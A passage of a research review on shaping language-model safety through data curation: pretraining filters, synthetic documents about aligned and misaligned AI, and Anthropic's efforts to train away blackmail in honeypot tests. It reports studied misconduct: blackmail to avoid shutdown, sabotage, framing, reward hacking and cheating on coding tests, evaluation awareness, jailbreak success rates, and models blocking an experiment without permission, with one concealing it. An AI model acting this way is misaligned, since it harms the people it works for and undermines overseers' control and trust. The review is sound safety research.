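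The blocklist, the fine-tuning text and the exam all came from the same collection of papers, so the filter matched the exam unusually well. A developer trying to remove a real danger would not have an exam that defined it so neatly. The models also had no chat training and could not hold a conversation or carry out a task, so the experiment did not test how filtering would interact with the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

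### Anthropic's filter

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues described a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Their filter targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, and tested them with WMDP questions.

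Filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

The change is much larger than the stated error of 0.4 points on each score, but it is only 2.9 points. General knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss.

By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a 50% reduction with the options shown and 84% with them hidden. This does not establish that it was the better filter, because the two teams used different models, data and question sets, and Anthropic's post gives neither the size of the models nor the share of documents removed. *Deep Ignorance* also deliberately removed too much so that it would miss as little as possible.

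Anthropic's most useful finding may be that a classifier's accuracy is a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered data and testing it. The team compared classifiers on synthetic documents, using a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, did best with 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94. But when the team filtered training data with the small model and used Claude as a second check, the model trained on that data had slightly more harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

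Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning and supplied text to future work, so their result corresponds only to the plain-exam columns in the table above.

### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text. An article about hydroponic farming might mention salmonella in one clause, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they tried to filter out medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving general biology.

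One of the two token-filtering methods tested lets the model read medical tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. The other replaces those tokens with a neutral placeholder, so the model never sees them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

With tokens removed from its training data, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps widened as the models grew, which is encouraging for using filtering on larger models.

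These figures probably overstate the practical difference. Predicting medical text is close to what the filter directly interferes with, and on two medical exams the largest model scored around chance with both kinds of filtering. Token filtering did have a clearly stronger effect on open-ended answers to health questions, which were often incoherent or false.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical text until the models matched the unfiltered one. For comparison, they did the same to a model treated with an unlearning method that, like circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject. At the largest size, the model with tokens removed needed 13 times as much text to recover as the unlearned model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much.

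That last figure casts some doubt on the claim in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering documents is more than ten times as durable as post-training safeguards, although the studies differ too much to contradict each other directly. One measured exam scores and the other prediction error, and medicine is a much broader subject than the one WMDP-Bio covers. Still, the durability of document filtering seems to depend heavily on the subject and on how recovery is defined. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover filtered or unlearned knowledge, though unlearning deteriorated faster.

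Rathi and Radford built this filter with the help of an interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. They selected about 600 of its features whose descriptions concerned medicine and used them to label tokens in a sample of documents. They then trained a smaller classifier, which takes less compute to run, on those labels to process the full dataset. If such a filter makes a model safer, interpretability contributed some of the improvement, but an ablation that removed the whole filter would attribute all of it to data curation.

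### Knowledge and dispositions

These experiments all measure a model's knowledge, and none of the main results shows whether the model would refuse a dangerous request. A filtered model may still comply when asked how to poison someone, but give bad advice.

In a separate test of refusals, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tried new questions of both kinds. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Filtering can therefore make later safety training easier or harder.

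They attribute the good result to the model only having to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. This works for a subject the model has barely encountered, but less well for finer distinctions. Simple probes on the filtered models' activations, for example, had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Familiarity also would not help a model recognize an insult or a manipulative request, since these use words that appear throughout its training data.

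*Deep Ignorance* includes a small test of this second kind of problem. The researchers tried to make two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from the *Safety Pretraining* project comply with harmful requests. One of the models had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. This filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was substantially easier to manipulate with a prompt full of bad examples. Circuit breaking worked well on both models.

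The researchers propose that filtering works for precise facts because a model can learn them only from a small set of documents. A tendency such as rudeness or compliance needs no rare facts, so removing its most obvious examples leaves the model many other ways to learn it. Some exposure to bad behavior may even help a model recognize and avoid it. This explanation fits the results so far but remains a hypothesis, and the models used in the test of harmful requests were very small.

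The distinction matters even more for misalignment. Deceiving a user, hiding a mistake or guessing a password, as the Opus 5 snapshot did, takes only ordinary knowledge of people and computers, and a model without that knowledge would be of little use. Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not try, filtering out papers that describe how an AI could scheme or sabotage its developers' work, in the hope of making models less capable of such behavior and less inclined to it.

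## Pretraining on documents about aligned and misaligned AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a broader version of the filter Chen and colleagues had suggested. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training data. For other models, they added millions of documents in which AI systems behave well or badly.

A base model learns to predict text about AI along with everything else. The web contains a lot of science fiction in which machines turn on their makers, as well as technical papers on how a real system might deceive its developers. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may predict that such an assistant would act like the AIs in its training data, and then act that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and it is the idea behind the experiment. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*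 (2026) describes a related theory, in which a model learns many characters during pretraining and post-training brings out one of them as the assistant. If that is right, text about AI could influence the assistant's character before post-training begins.

### Four versions of one model

The models matched those in *Deep Ignorance* in size (6.9 billion parameters) and in the amount of ordinary training text. The unfiltered model started from that project's unfiltered model, and Kyle O'Brien worked on both projects.

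For the filtered model, the team deleted every document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet", and every document that mentioned an AI, a robot or something similar together with a negative word such as "kills" or "deceives". They removed 9.3% of the pretraining data this way and repeated some of the remaining text to replace it. The filter was deliberately crude, and it even removed a podcast transcript that mainly advertised a networking course.

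The other two models received the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. There were two sets of documents, both describing AI systems that faced similar high-stakes decisions. The systems acted as their developers would want in one set but not in the other. The documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. For example, one question asks the model to design its successor, and the model can either make the successor share its developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. Articles, essays and podcasts were the source for 2,671 questions, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other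 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them. The team asked every question in eight versions, varying the wording and the order of the two answers.

All the models then received the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference training. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before and after post-training. The figures after post-training were measured with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The last row shows a fifth model, which combined filtering with the aligned documents.

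| Training data | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Filtered, aligned documents added | 4% | 4% | 7% | 6% |

Before post-training, the aligned documents lowered the rate on the article questions by 36 points, and filtering lowered it by 14. The aligned documents worked just as well on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorized answers. The misaligned documents raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook ones.

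The standard errors are only one or two points, but they measure variation between the eight versions of each question, not between training runs. The team trained each model once, at a cost of roughly $35,000.

### What post-training left

The aligned documents still made a difference of 25 points after post-training (34% against 9%). The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the test questions were about deception, power-seeking and similar behavior, so the result doesn't show that the documents contribute more to alignment than post-training does.

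The system prompt also accounts for much of the apparent effect of post-training. With a prompt that said only "You are an AI assistant", the unfiltered model gave misaligned answers 41% of the time after post-training, compared with 45% before. A prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered the rate to 34%. For the model pretrained with aligned documents, the rate was 12% with the first prompt and 9% with the second.

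For comparison, Tice and colleagues ran the test on OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size that was not trained on the synthetic documents. With the longer prompt, it gave misaligned answers 8% of the time. OLMo 2 is more capable and differs in many other ways, but its result suggests that ordinary training can work as well on these questions as training on the aligned documents did.

The fifth model shows how filtering and added documents interact. Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points without the aligned documents and by 5 points with them. After post-training, these reductions shrank to 6 and 2 points, so the two kinds of curation overlap when measured in points. In relative terms they hardly interact, because filtering removed roughly a fifth of the misaligned answers that remained after post-training, with or without the aligned documents. A reduction of 2 points is small for a filter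 that discards nearly a tenth of the training data.

### Adding the documents late

Few developers would want to restart pretraining to try out a new set of documents, so the team trained more models, adding the documents either only in midtraining or only in a short stage of one billion tokens after it. Both versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, less than a tenth of the amount used for the original models. The table shows results for the article questions, again with the longer system prompt after post-training.

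| When the model saw the documents | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 34% | 45% | 34% |
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| After midtraining only | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

Documents added late had the largest effect on the base models, probably because little further training followed to dilute them. Post-training removed much of this advantage. In the base models, adding aligned documents at the very end worked far better than spreading them throughout (1% against 9%), but after post-training the two were equal. A developer who tested only base models would therefore overestimate the benefit of adding the documents at the end.

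Training on documents about aligned AI came with some loss of general ability. The average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the unfiltered model, 45% for the model trained on the documents throughout, and 47% for the model given them late in training. Scores on two of the tests, which cover easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning, each fell by 11 points when the documents were used throughout. The fifth model, which combined the same documents with filtering, showed no such drop on either test but did much worse at mathematics. Each model was trained only once, so it is hard to know how much of this is chance.

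Tice and colleagues also tried stories that portray AI positively, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these had much less effect than the documents about specific decisions. Many of the words in the stories describe plot and scenery, so they may contain less information about how an AI should act. The stories also resemble the test questions much less, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the other documents may have worked mainly because they resembled those questions.

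### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues (March 2026), tested the same documents on a stronger model. The model was about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, and had finished its standard pretraining. One copy then trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither.

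The team then trained all three copies to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions with checkable answers. It left out safety training to avoid obscuring the documents' effect. In every test, the models reasoned in writing before answering or acting.

On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the copy trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies chose the aligned answer much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, which left less room for the documents to help.

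The team then ran seven conversational tests. One took real ChatGPT conversations that tended to provoke deception and checked what each model would say next. Another gave the model a reason to blackmail someone who was about to replace it. The aligned and misaligned documents produced models with similar scores on five of the seven tests. The models trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail but worse on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult decisions.

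The agentic tests checked whether the models would secretly break rules, underperform on purpose or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The copy trained on documents about aligned AI did best on some tests and worst on another, and on average the three copies did not differ significantly. Additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents, and it improved scores on every conversational test except blackmail.

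### Why the effect faded

The amount of data probably does not explain much of the gap between the two studies. OpenAI used 340 million tokens of synthetic text, and Tice and colleagues got a large effect from 500 million tokens added late. OpenAI notes that a larger model might need more, but the smaller models' rates had mostly settled early in midtraining, which suggests that fewer documents might have been enough for them.

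When the documents were added doesn't seem to be the main reason either. OpenAI added them after pretraining, and the late versions in the original study, which added them at a similar point, kept most of the benefit through post-training. However, OpenAI trained on the documents alone, while the original study mixed them with ordinary text, and neither study tested whether this matters.

Reasoning and reinforcement learning are more plausible causes. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a model after it had read documents about a set of rules. When the model next learned its task by imitating examples, the documents increased its tendency to follow the rules by 34%. When it learned through reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was only 8%. In a version with written reasoning, the model often reasoned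 about the rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the more profitable option anyway. But reinforcement learning does not always erase such effects. The effects of Anthropic's document training persisted through it, and in OpenAI's own experiment, models that had gone through reinforcement learning and reasoned before answering still differed on the multiple-choice questions.

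The remaining explanation, the type of test, has the best support because OpenAI saw the effect appear and disappear in the same three models. A multiple-choice question spells out the decision and both options, much as the documents do, whereas an agent working on an impossible coding task has to notice that editing the tests would be dishonest. The documents may have taught the models what an AI is supposed to choose when someone describes the choice, without changing much of what they do when nobody points it out.

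This explanation is also limited, because the agentic tests differed from the questions in subject, length and realism as well as format, and it isn't clear which of these differences mattered. The smaller models could not have taken the agentic tests, so the original result may be just as narrow as OpenAI's, or aligned documents may help weaker models more broadly than stronger ones.

Evaluation awareness could also have affected either study. Many of the documents describe AI systems under test, and a model that has read hundreds of thousands of them may get better at recognizing when it is being tested. OpenAI raised this possibility but did not measure it.

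### When bad examples help

Strangely, in the original study, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout its training gave fewer misaligned answers after post-training than the unfiltered model did (21% against 34%). Similarly, in OpenAI's study, the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI matched or beat the copy with no added documents on every conversational test.

The most likely explanation is that curation and post-training interact. The misaligned documents made the small model 6 points worse before post-training but 13 points better after it. Learning about bad behavior in pretraining may make a model easier to train out of it.

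Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the total. They trained each version twice.

Their explanation concerns the directions in a model's activations that represent different features. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature,

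*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|,

where each *v* is a direction of length one. The value is 0 if a feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with another. In a tiny artificial network, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of it reduced the overlap. If the same holds for toxicity, a model trained on very clean text will have no distinct direction for it, and steering against toxicity will disturb other things as well.

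Probes gave some support for this in the larger models. On average, they detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on clean data, and more of the 4chan-trained model's components were especially good at detecting it.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained with 10% 4chan data. The scores measure how toxic each model's text was on one of the two test sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

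| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but with every treatment it was less toxic. Weak steering lowered toxicity by 33 points in the 4chan model and by 5 points in the clean one. Weak steering also made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did less damage to its ability to predict ordinary text. Steering is an interpretability method, so interpretability's contribution here depended heavily on data curation.

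With more than 10% 4chan data, toxicity under steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. The benefit for supervised fine-tuning was under 2 points. Li and colleagues also ran a jailbreak attack, which succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests against the clean model with strong steering and on 38.5% against the 4chan model. With so few requests, that difference could easily be due to chance.

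*Safety Pretraining* suggests that the framing of bad material matters as well as its presence. Its researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web data and gave them all the same safety training. At that point, the models complied with hardly any harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which weakened the safety training and exposed differences in how often the models complied:

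| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With unsafe text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| With refusals of harmful requests also added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons also added | 20.0% |

Removing unsafe text made the model worse, but rewriting it helped. The researchers' explanation is that the model trained without unsafe text never learned what it looks like. The narrower range of training text may also have contributed. They credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but adding the lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 points, while adding the refusals lowered it by 8.5. The researchers added each ingredient on top of the previous ones, so a different order might have given different figures.

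This fits the aligned documents in *Alignment Pretraining*, many of which describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and decides against it. The model therefore learns about the bad option together with the reasons to reject it. The filtered model rarely encountered either. Filtering still helped in that study, unlike in *Safety Pretraining*, so removing bad examples does not always backfire.

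The explanation from toxic text fits the misaligned documents less well. They helped only when they were included throughout training, and adding the same kind of document late made the final model worse (42% or 43% against 34%). The model trained on misaligned documents throughout began to improve during the first part of midtraining, before post-training started and while it was still being trained on more of them. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for that. Early exposure may give a model time to form a clear concept of misalignment, while late exposure mostly teaches it the behavior, but this does not obviously explain the improvement during midtraining. Tice and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could use probes to check whether the one with misaligned documents represents misalignment more distinctly.

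OpenAI's result differs from these because its misaligned documents came late but did no harm outside the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment failures more salient to the model, which may have helped it learn good behavior during reinforcement learning. This hypothesis would explain why aligned and misaligned documents had such similar effects in conversation, but nobody has tested it directly.

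### When later training pulls the other way

Nobody seems to have repeated the full pretraining experiment since March 2026. The closest follow-up, by Baines and colleagues, used models with up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks that follow a charter prioritizing crews with less recent work, and others on documents about clerks that always choose the cheapest crew.

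The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. In new cases where the principles conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had first trained on documents about the charter. A model that had first trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had therefore determined how the models generalized from ambiguous training, which is what developers hope midtraining will do.

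The effect was fragile. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favored profit made the model midtrained on documents about the charter follow it only 13% of the time. The replacements contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, while midtraining used 190 million. In conversation, the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so someone who only talked to it would not have noticed the change.

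The result is worrying because real post-training data probably contains some examples that reward the wrong thing. However, the evidence comes from a simple fictional task, and mostly from single training runs. A preference for the cheapest option may also be easier to bring out than a preference for honesty, which models encounter in many other parts of their training.

The documents also did less for rules that later training never demonstrated. When fine-tuning covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. This is another reason to think the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* worked partly because they showed an AI making nearly the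 same decisions that the test required.

Later training on unrelated material seems much less of a threat. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and misalignment rates stayed roughly the same. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports made all four models misaligned well beyond those subjects, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. The model trained on aligned documents was no more resistant than the others.

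*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about reward hacking, in which a model cheats on its training tasks. It used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking was compatible with being aligned, in the hope that the model could then learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways. The model adopted the belief and defended it in debate, but it still became more broadly misaligned once it learned to cheat. Putting the same idea in the prompt during reinforcement learning worked much better, and those models scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

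## Documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning in Claude's training

Anthropic also uses synthetic documents to train its commercial Claude models, and it reports better results than OpenAI did. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the company tried to train Claude out of one failure. They varied three stages of training: synthetic documents about how Claude should behave, demonstrations (chat transcripts with good answers), and reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behavior.

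### The failure

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. In the best-known scenario, an AI agent reading a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the post, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. A test like this, which gives a model an apparent opportunity to gain by misbehaving, is called a honeypot evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues used three of them, covering blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

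Post-training might have accidentally rewarded the behavior, or the behavior might have come from pretraining and post-training did too little to change it. The team favors the second explanation. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat without agent tools. The model may have treated the email scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction tend to act. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have improved the Claude character more than the model's general expectations about AI.

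Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have appeared in their pretraining data.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

The team first tried training on situations much like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, for example by sabotaging a competing AI. A language model checked the transcripts and kept only those in which the assistant resisted. Training on about 10,000 of them lowered the average misalignment rate on the three honeypots from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for preference training worked even less well, probably because that model also judged such situations poorly.

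This is a surprisingly small gain, since every transcript showed the right behavior in a situation close to the test. To get better answers, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt while generating the transcripts and removed them before training. The most successful instructions told the model to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and let humans make the final decision. The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts, but with the instructions it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%. That figure may be slightly optimistic, because it is for the best of several instructions compared on the same test. The number of examples does not explain the improvement, because some of the comparisons gave similar results with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts.

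*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found a similar weakness in filtering with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on synthetic transcripts of an agent using tools made the model more likely to leak information in a honeypot scenario. Removing the harmful actions from the transcripts did not meaningfully lower the rate of leaks. The model evidently can learn from more of a transcript than the final action, so a filter that checks only that action may miss much of what affects the model's behavior.

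Anthropic's most efficient dataset consisted of transcripts, which the team calls "difficult advice", in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant what to do. It contained no honeypots, and the assistant has nothing to gain and no tools to misuse. In one transcript, a user responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity wants to let automated defenses act more often without human approval. The assistant declines to recommend a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving up human control.

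| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypot transcripts, filtered | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot transcripts with ethical reasons | 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To produce the advice, the team first had Claude draft a scenario from a section of *Claude's constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants Claude to have. Claude then improved the user's message and wrote an answer, with an instruction in the system prompt to follow the constitution. Finally, a new instance of Claude read the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

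An ablation showed that the last step, rewriting the answer, was crucial. When it was skipped, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no added training. Skipping only the rewriting of the user's message gave a rate of 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline. Merely showing an assistant giving ethical advice therefore did very little unless the advice was of higher quality. It is unclear from the ablation which changes to the answers mattered.

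This result also complicates Anthropic's claim that the advice was 28 times as efficient as the honeypot transcripts. The figure compares 3 million tokens with 85 million, but the team describes the final rewriting only for the advice. With instructions in the system prompt and no rewriting, the honeypot transcripts brought the rate down to 3% and the advice only to 19%, although the honeypot set was also much larger. A fair comparison would use equal amounts of text and prepare the answers in the same way.

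### A better score on a familiar test

Training on honeypot transcripts lowered the honeypot score but did not improve results on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best in the assessment's overall category for misaligned behavior, even though its training set was much smaller and much less like the honeypots.

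Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained only two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

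Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. They saw blackmail as a symptom of a broader problem. If a developer trains away the symptom, the broader problem may remain, and the test will no longer reveal it. They consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to a particular jailbreak, where the test covers most of what the developer wants to fix.

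Anthropic also writes that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on its agentic misalignment evaluation. The score means little for Haiku 4.5, which had trained on similar scenarios and often stated that it was being tested. Because of these statements, Anthropic left the full results out of the model's system card and said it did not trust them to represent how the model would behave in a real situation. Later models' perfect scores are more informative because Anthropic did not train those models on the honeypots, but the scenarios were well known by then.

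New scenarios still revealed problems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI company that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to, out of concern that it would stop an AI from withdrawing its consent. In 20 runs per model, Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission 8 times, Opus 4.6 13 times, Opus 4.7 twice and Opus 4.8 5 times. The Claude models always told the team what they had done, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and concealed it in 11.

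The researchers developed this scenario partly by trying it on Opus 4.5, so the figures don't rank the models fairly. But they do show that a model with a perfect score on the blackmail test may still override the people it works for. More training in ethical reasoning might not prevent this, since the models seemed to be acting on an ethical concern.

### Documents about Claude's constitution

To change the model's expectations about AI, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Claude listed types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes, and then drafted, rewrote and scored the documents. Some were meant to be neutral or critical, as real discussion would be. The researchers then trained each model on the documents, followed by a small set of ordinary chat transcripts so that it could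 work as an assistant.

The team also trained on stories about AIs that behave well, and 14 million tokens of them were enough to lower the honeypot rate significantly, although nobody had asked for stories about blackmail or anything like it. A large collection of constitutional documents that emphasized positive stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another mixture of more than 300 million tokens lowered it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the team added documents up to 350 million tokens.

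The demonstration and document experiments used different models and starting measurements, so their final misbehavior rates of 3% and 19% don't show that demonstrations work better. The demonstration experiments started at 22%, an average over three honeypots for Claude Sonnet 4, which had already been through safety training. The document experiments started at 65%, a rate for blackmail alone in a model with only light chat training. The documents therefore had more misbehavior to remove, and they reduced it by more percentage points.

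Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents cut misaligned behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories describe how an AI character thinks and feels as it handles criticism or sets boundaries, often in an ordinary conversation. Tice and colleagues had found that positive stories did little compared with documents about specific decisions. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they narrate the reasons for a decision, but the two studies also used different models. The Anthropic team does not know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have the same effect.

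The format of the text also affected what the models learned. The team turned each set of documents into chat transcripts in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and invented fewer details about it than models trained on the transcripts. On open-ended questions about values, the documents had only a slight advantage. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while a chat transcript full of unfamiliar claims may teach the assistant to make things up.

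Across the experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less often. This is some evidence that the models were not just memorizing the constitution without following it, but it is not conclusive, since training on more documents could improve all three separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap persisted even in Opus 4.5, so the models had not fully applied the description of Claude to themselves.

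### What reinforcement learning did afterwards

To find out whether these gains would last, the team prepared four versions of a smaller model:

- one trained only on general demonstrations, mostly of harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding;
- one trained on constitutional documents and then the same general demonstrations;
- one trained on the documents and then high-quality demonstrations of harmless behavior;
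- one trained on the documents and then high-quality answers about its values and beliefs.

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmlessness. Anthropic reports that the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout on the honeypots, the constitution tests and the automated assessment. The version without documents also improved, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning had caused the blackmail.

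In the longer post, Kutasov and colleagues go further and write that the documents and demonstrations interact positively with reinforcement learning. Measured in percentage points, a positive interaction would require the lead to grow during reinforcement learning, not just persist.

None of the four versions used the high-quality demonstrations without documents. The experiment therefore measures what documents add to ordinary demonstrations and what better demonstrations add to documents, but not what documents add to high-quality demonstrations. An earlier experiment that Khursheed led gives some reason to think they could add very little. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, adding documents to demonstrations based on a constitution did not improve alignment when the researchers trained a model to comply with all requests, and it increased misbehavior that appeared only under certain conditions.

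Reinforcement learning for harmlessness is also an easy test of whether the documents' effect lasts, because it pushes the model in the same direction as the documents. A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's results, objected that the team had not tried reinforcement learning for helpfulness or capabilities, and suspected that Claude had resorted to blackmail in an effort to be helpful. The objection has some force, because the benefit of OpenAI's documents largely disappeared after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks reward cheating.

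Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested that harder case in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. Roger works at Anthropic, but the model was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They took it through all three stages using a short constitution with five rules, including to avoid harm, never game an evaluation, and prefer certain cheeses. They included the cheese rule because the original model had no such preference, so any change would be easy to measure. After training, the model almost always chose the cheeses the constitution favored.

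The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's share of seriously harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. For the models trained on the constitution, the share reached 60% after 60 steps, and after 120 it was roughly the same as the original model's. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following the constitution on some other prompts, the share still reached 65%.

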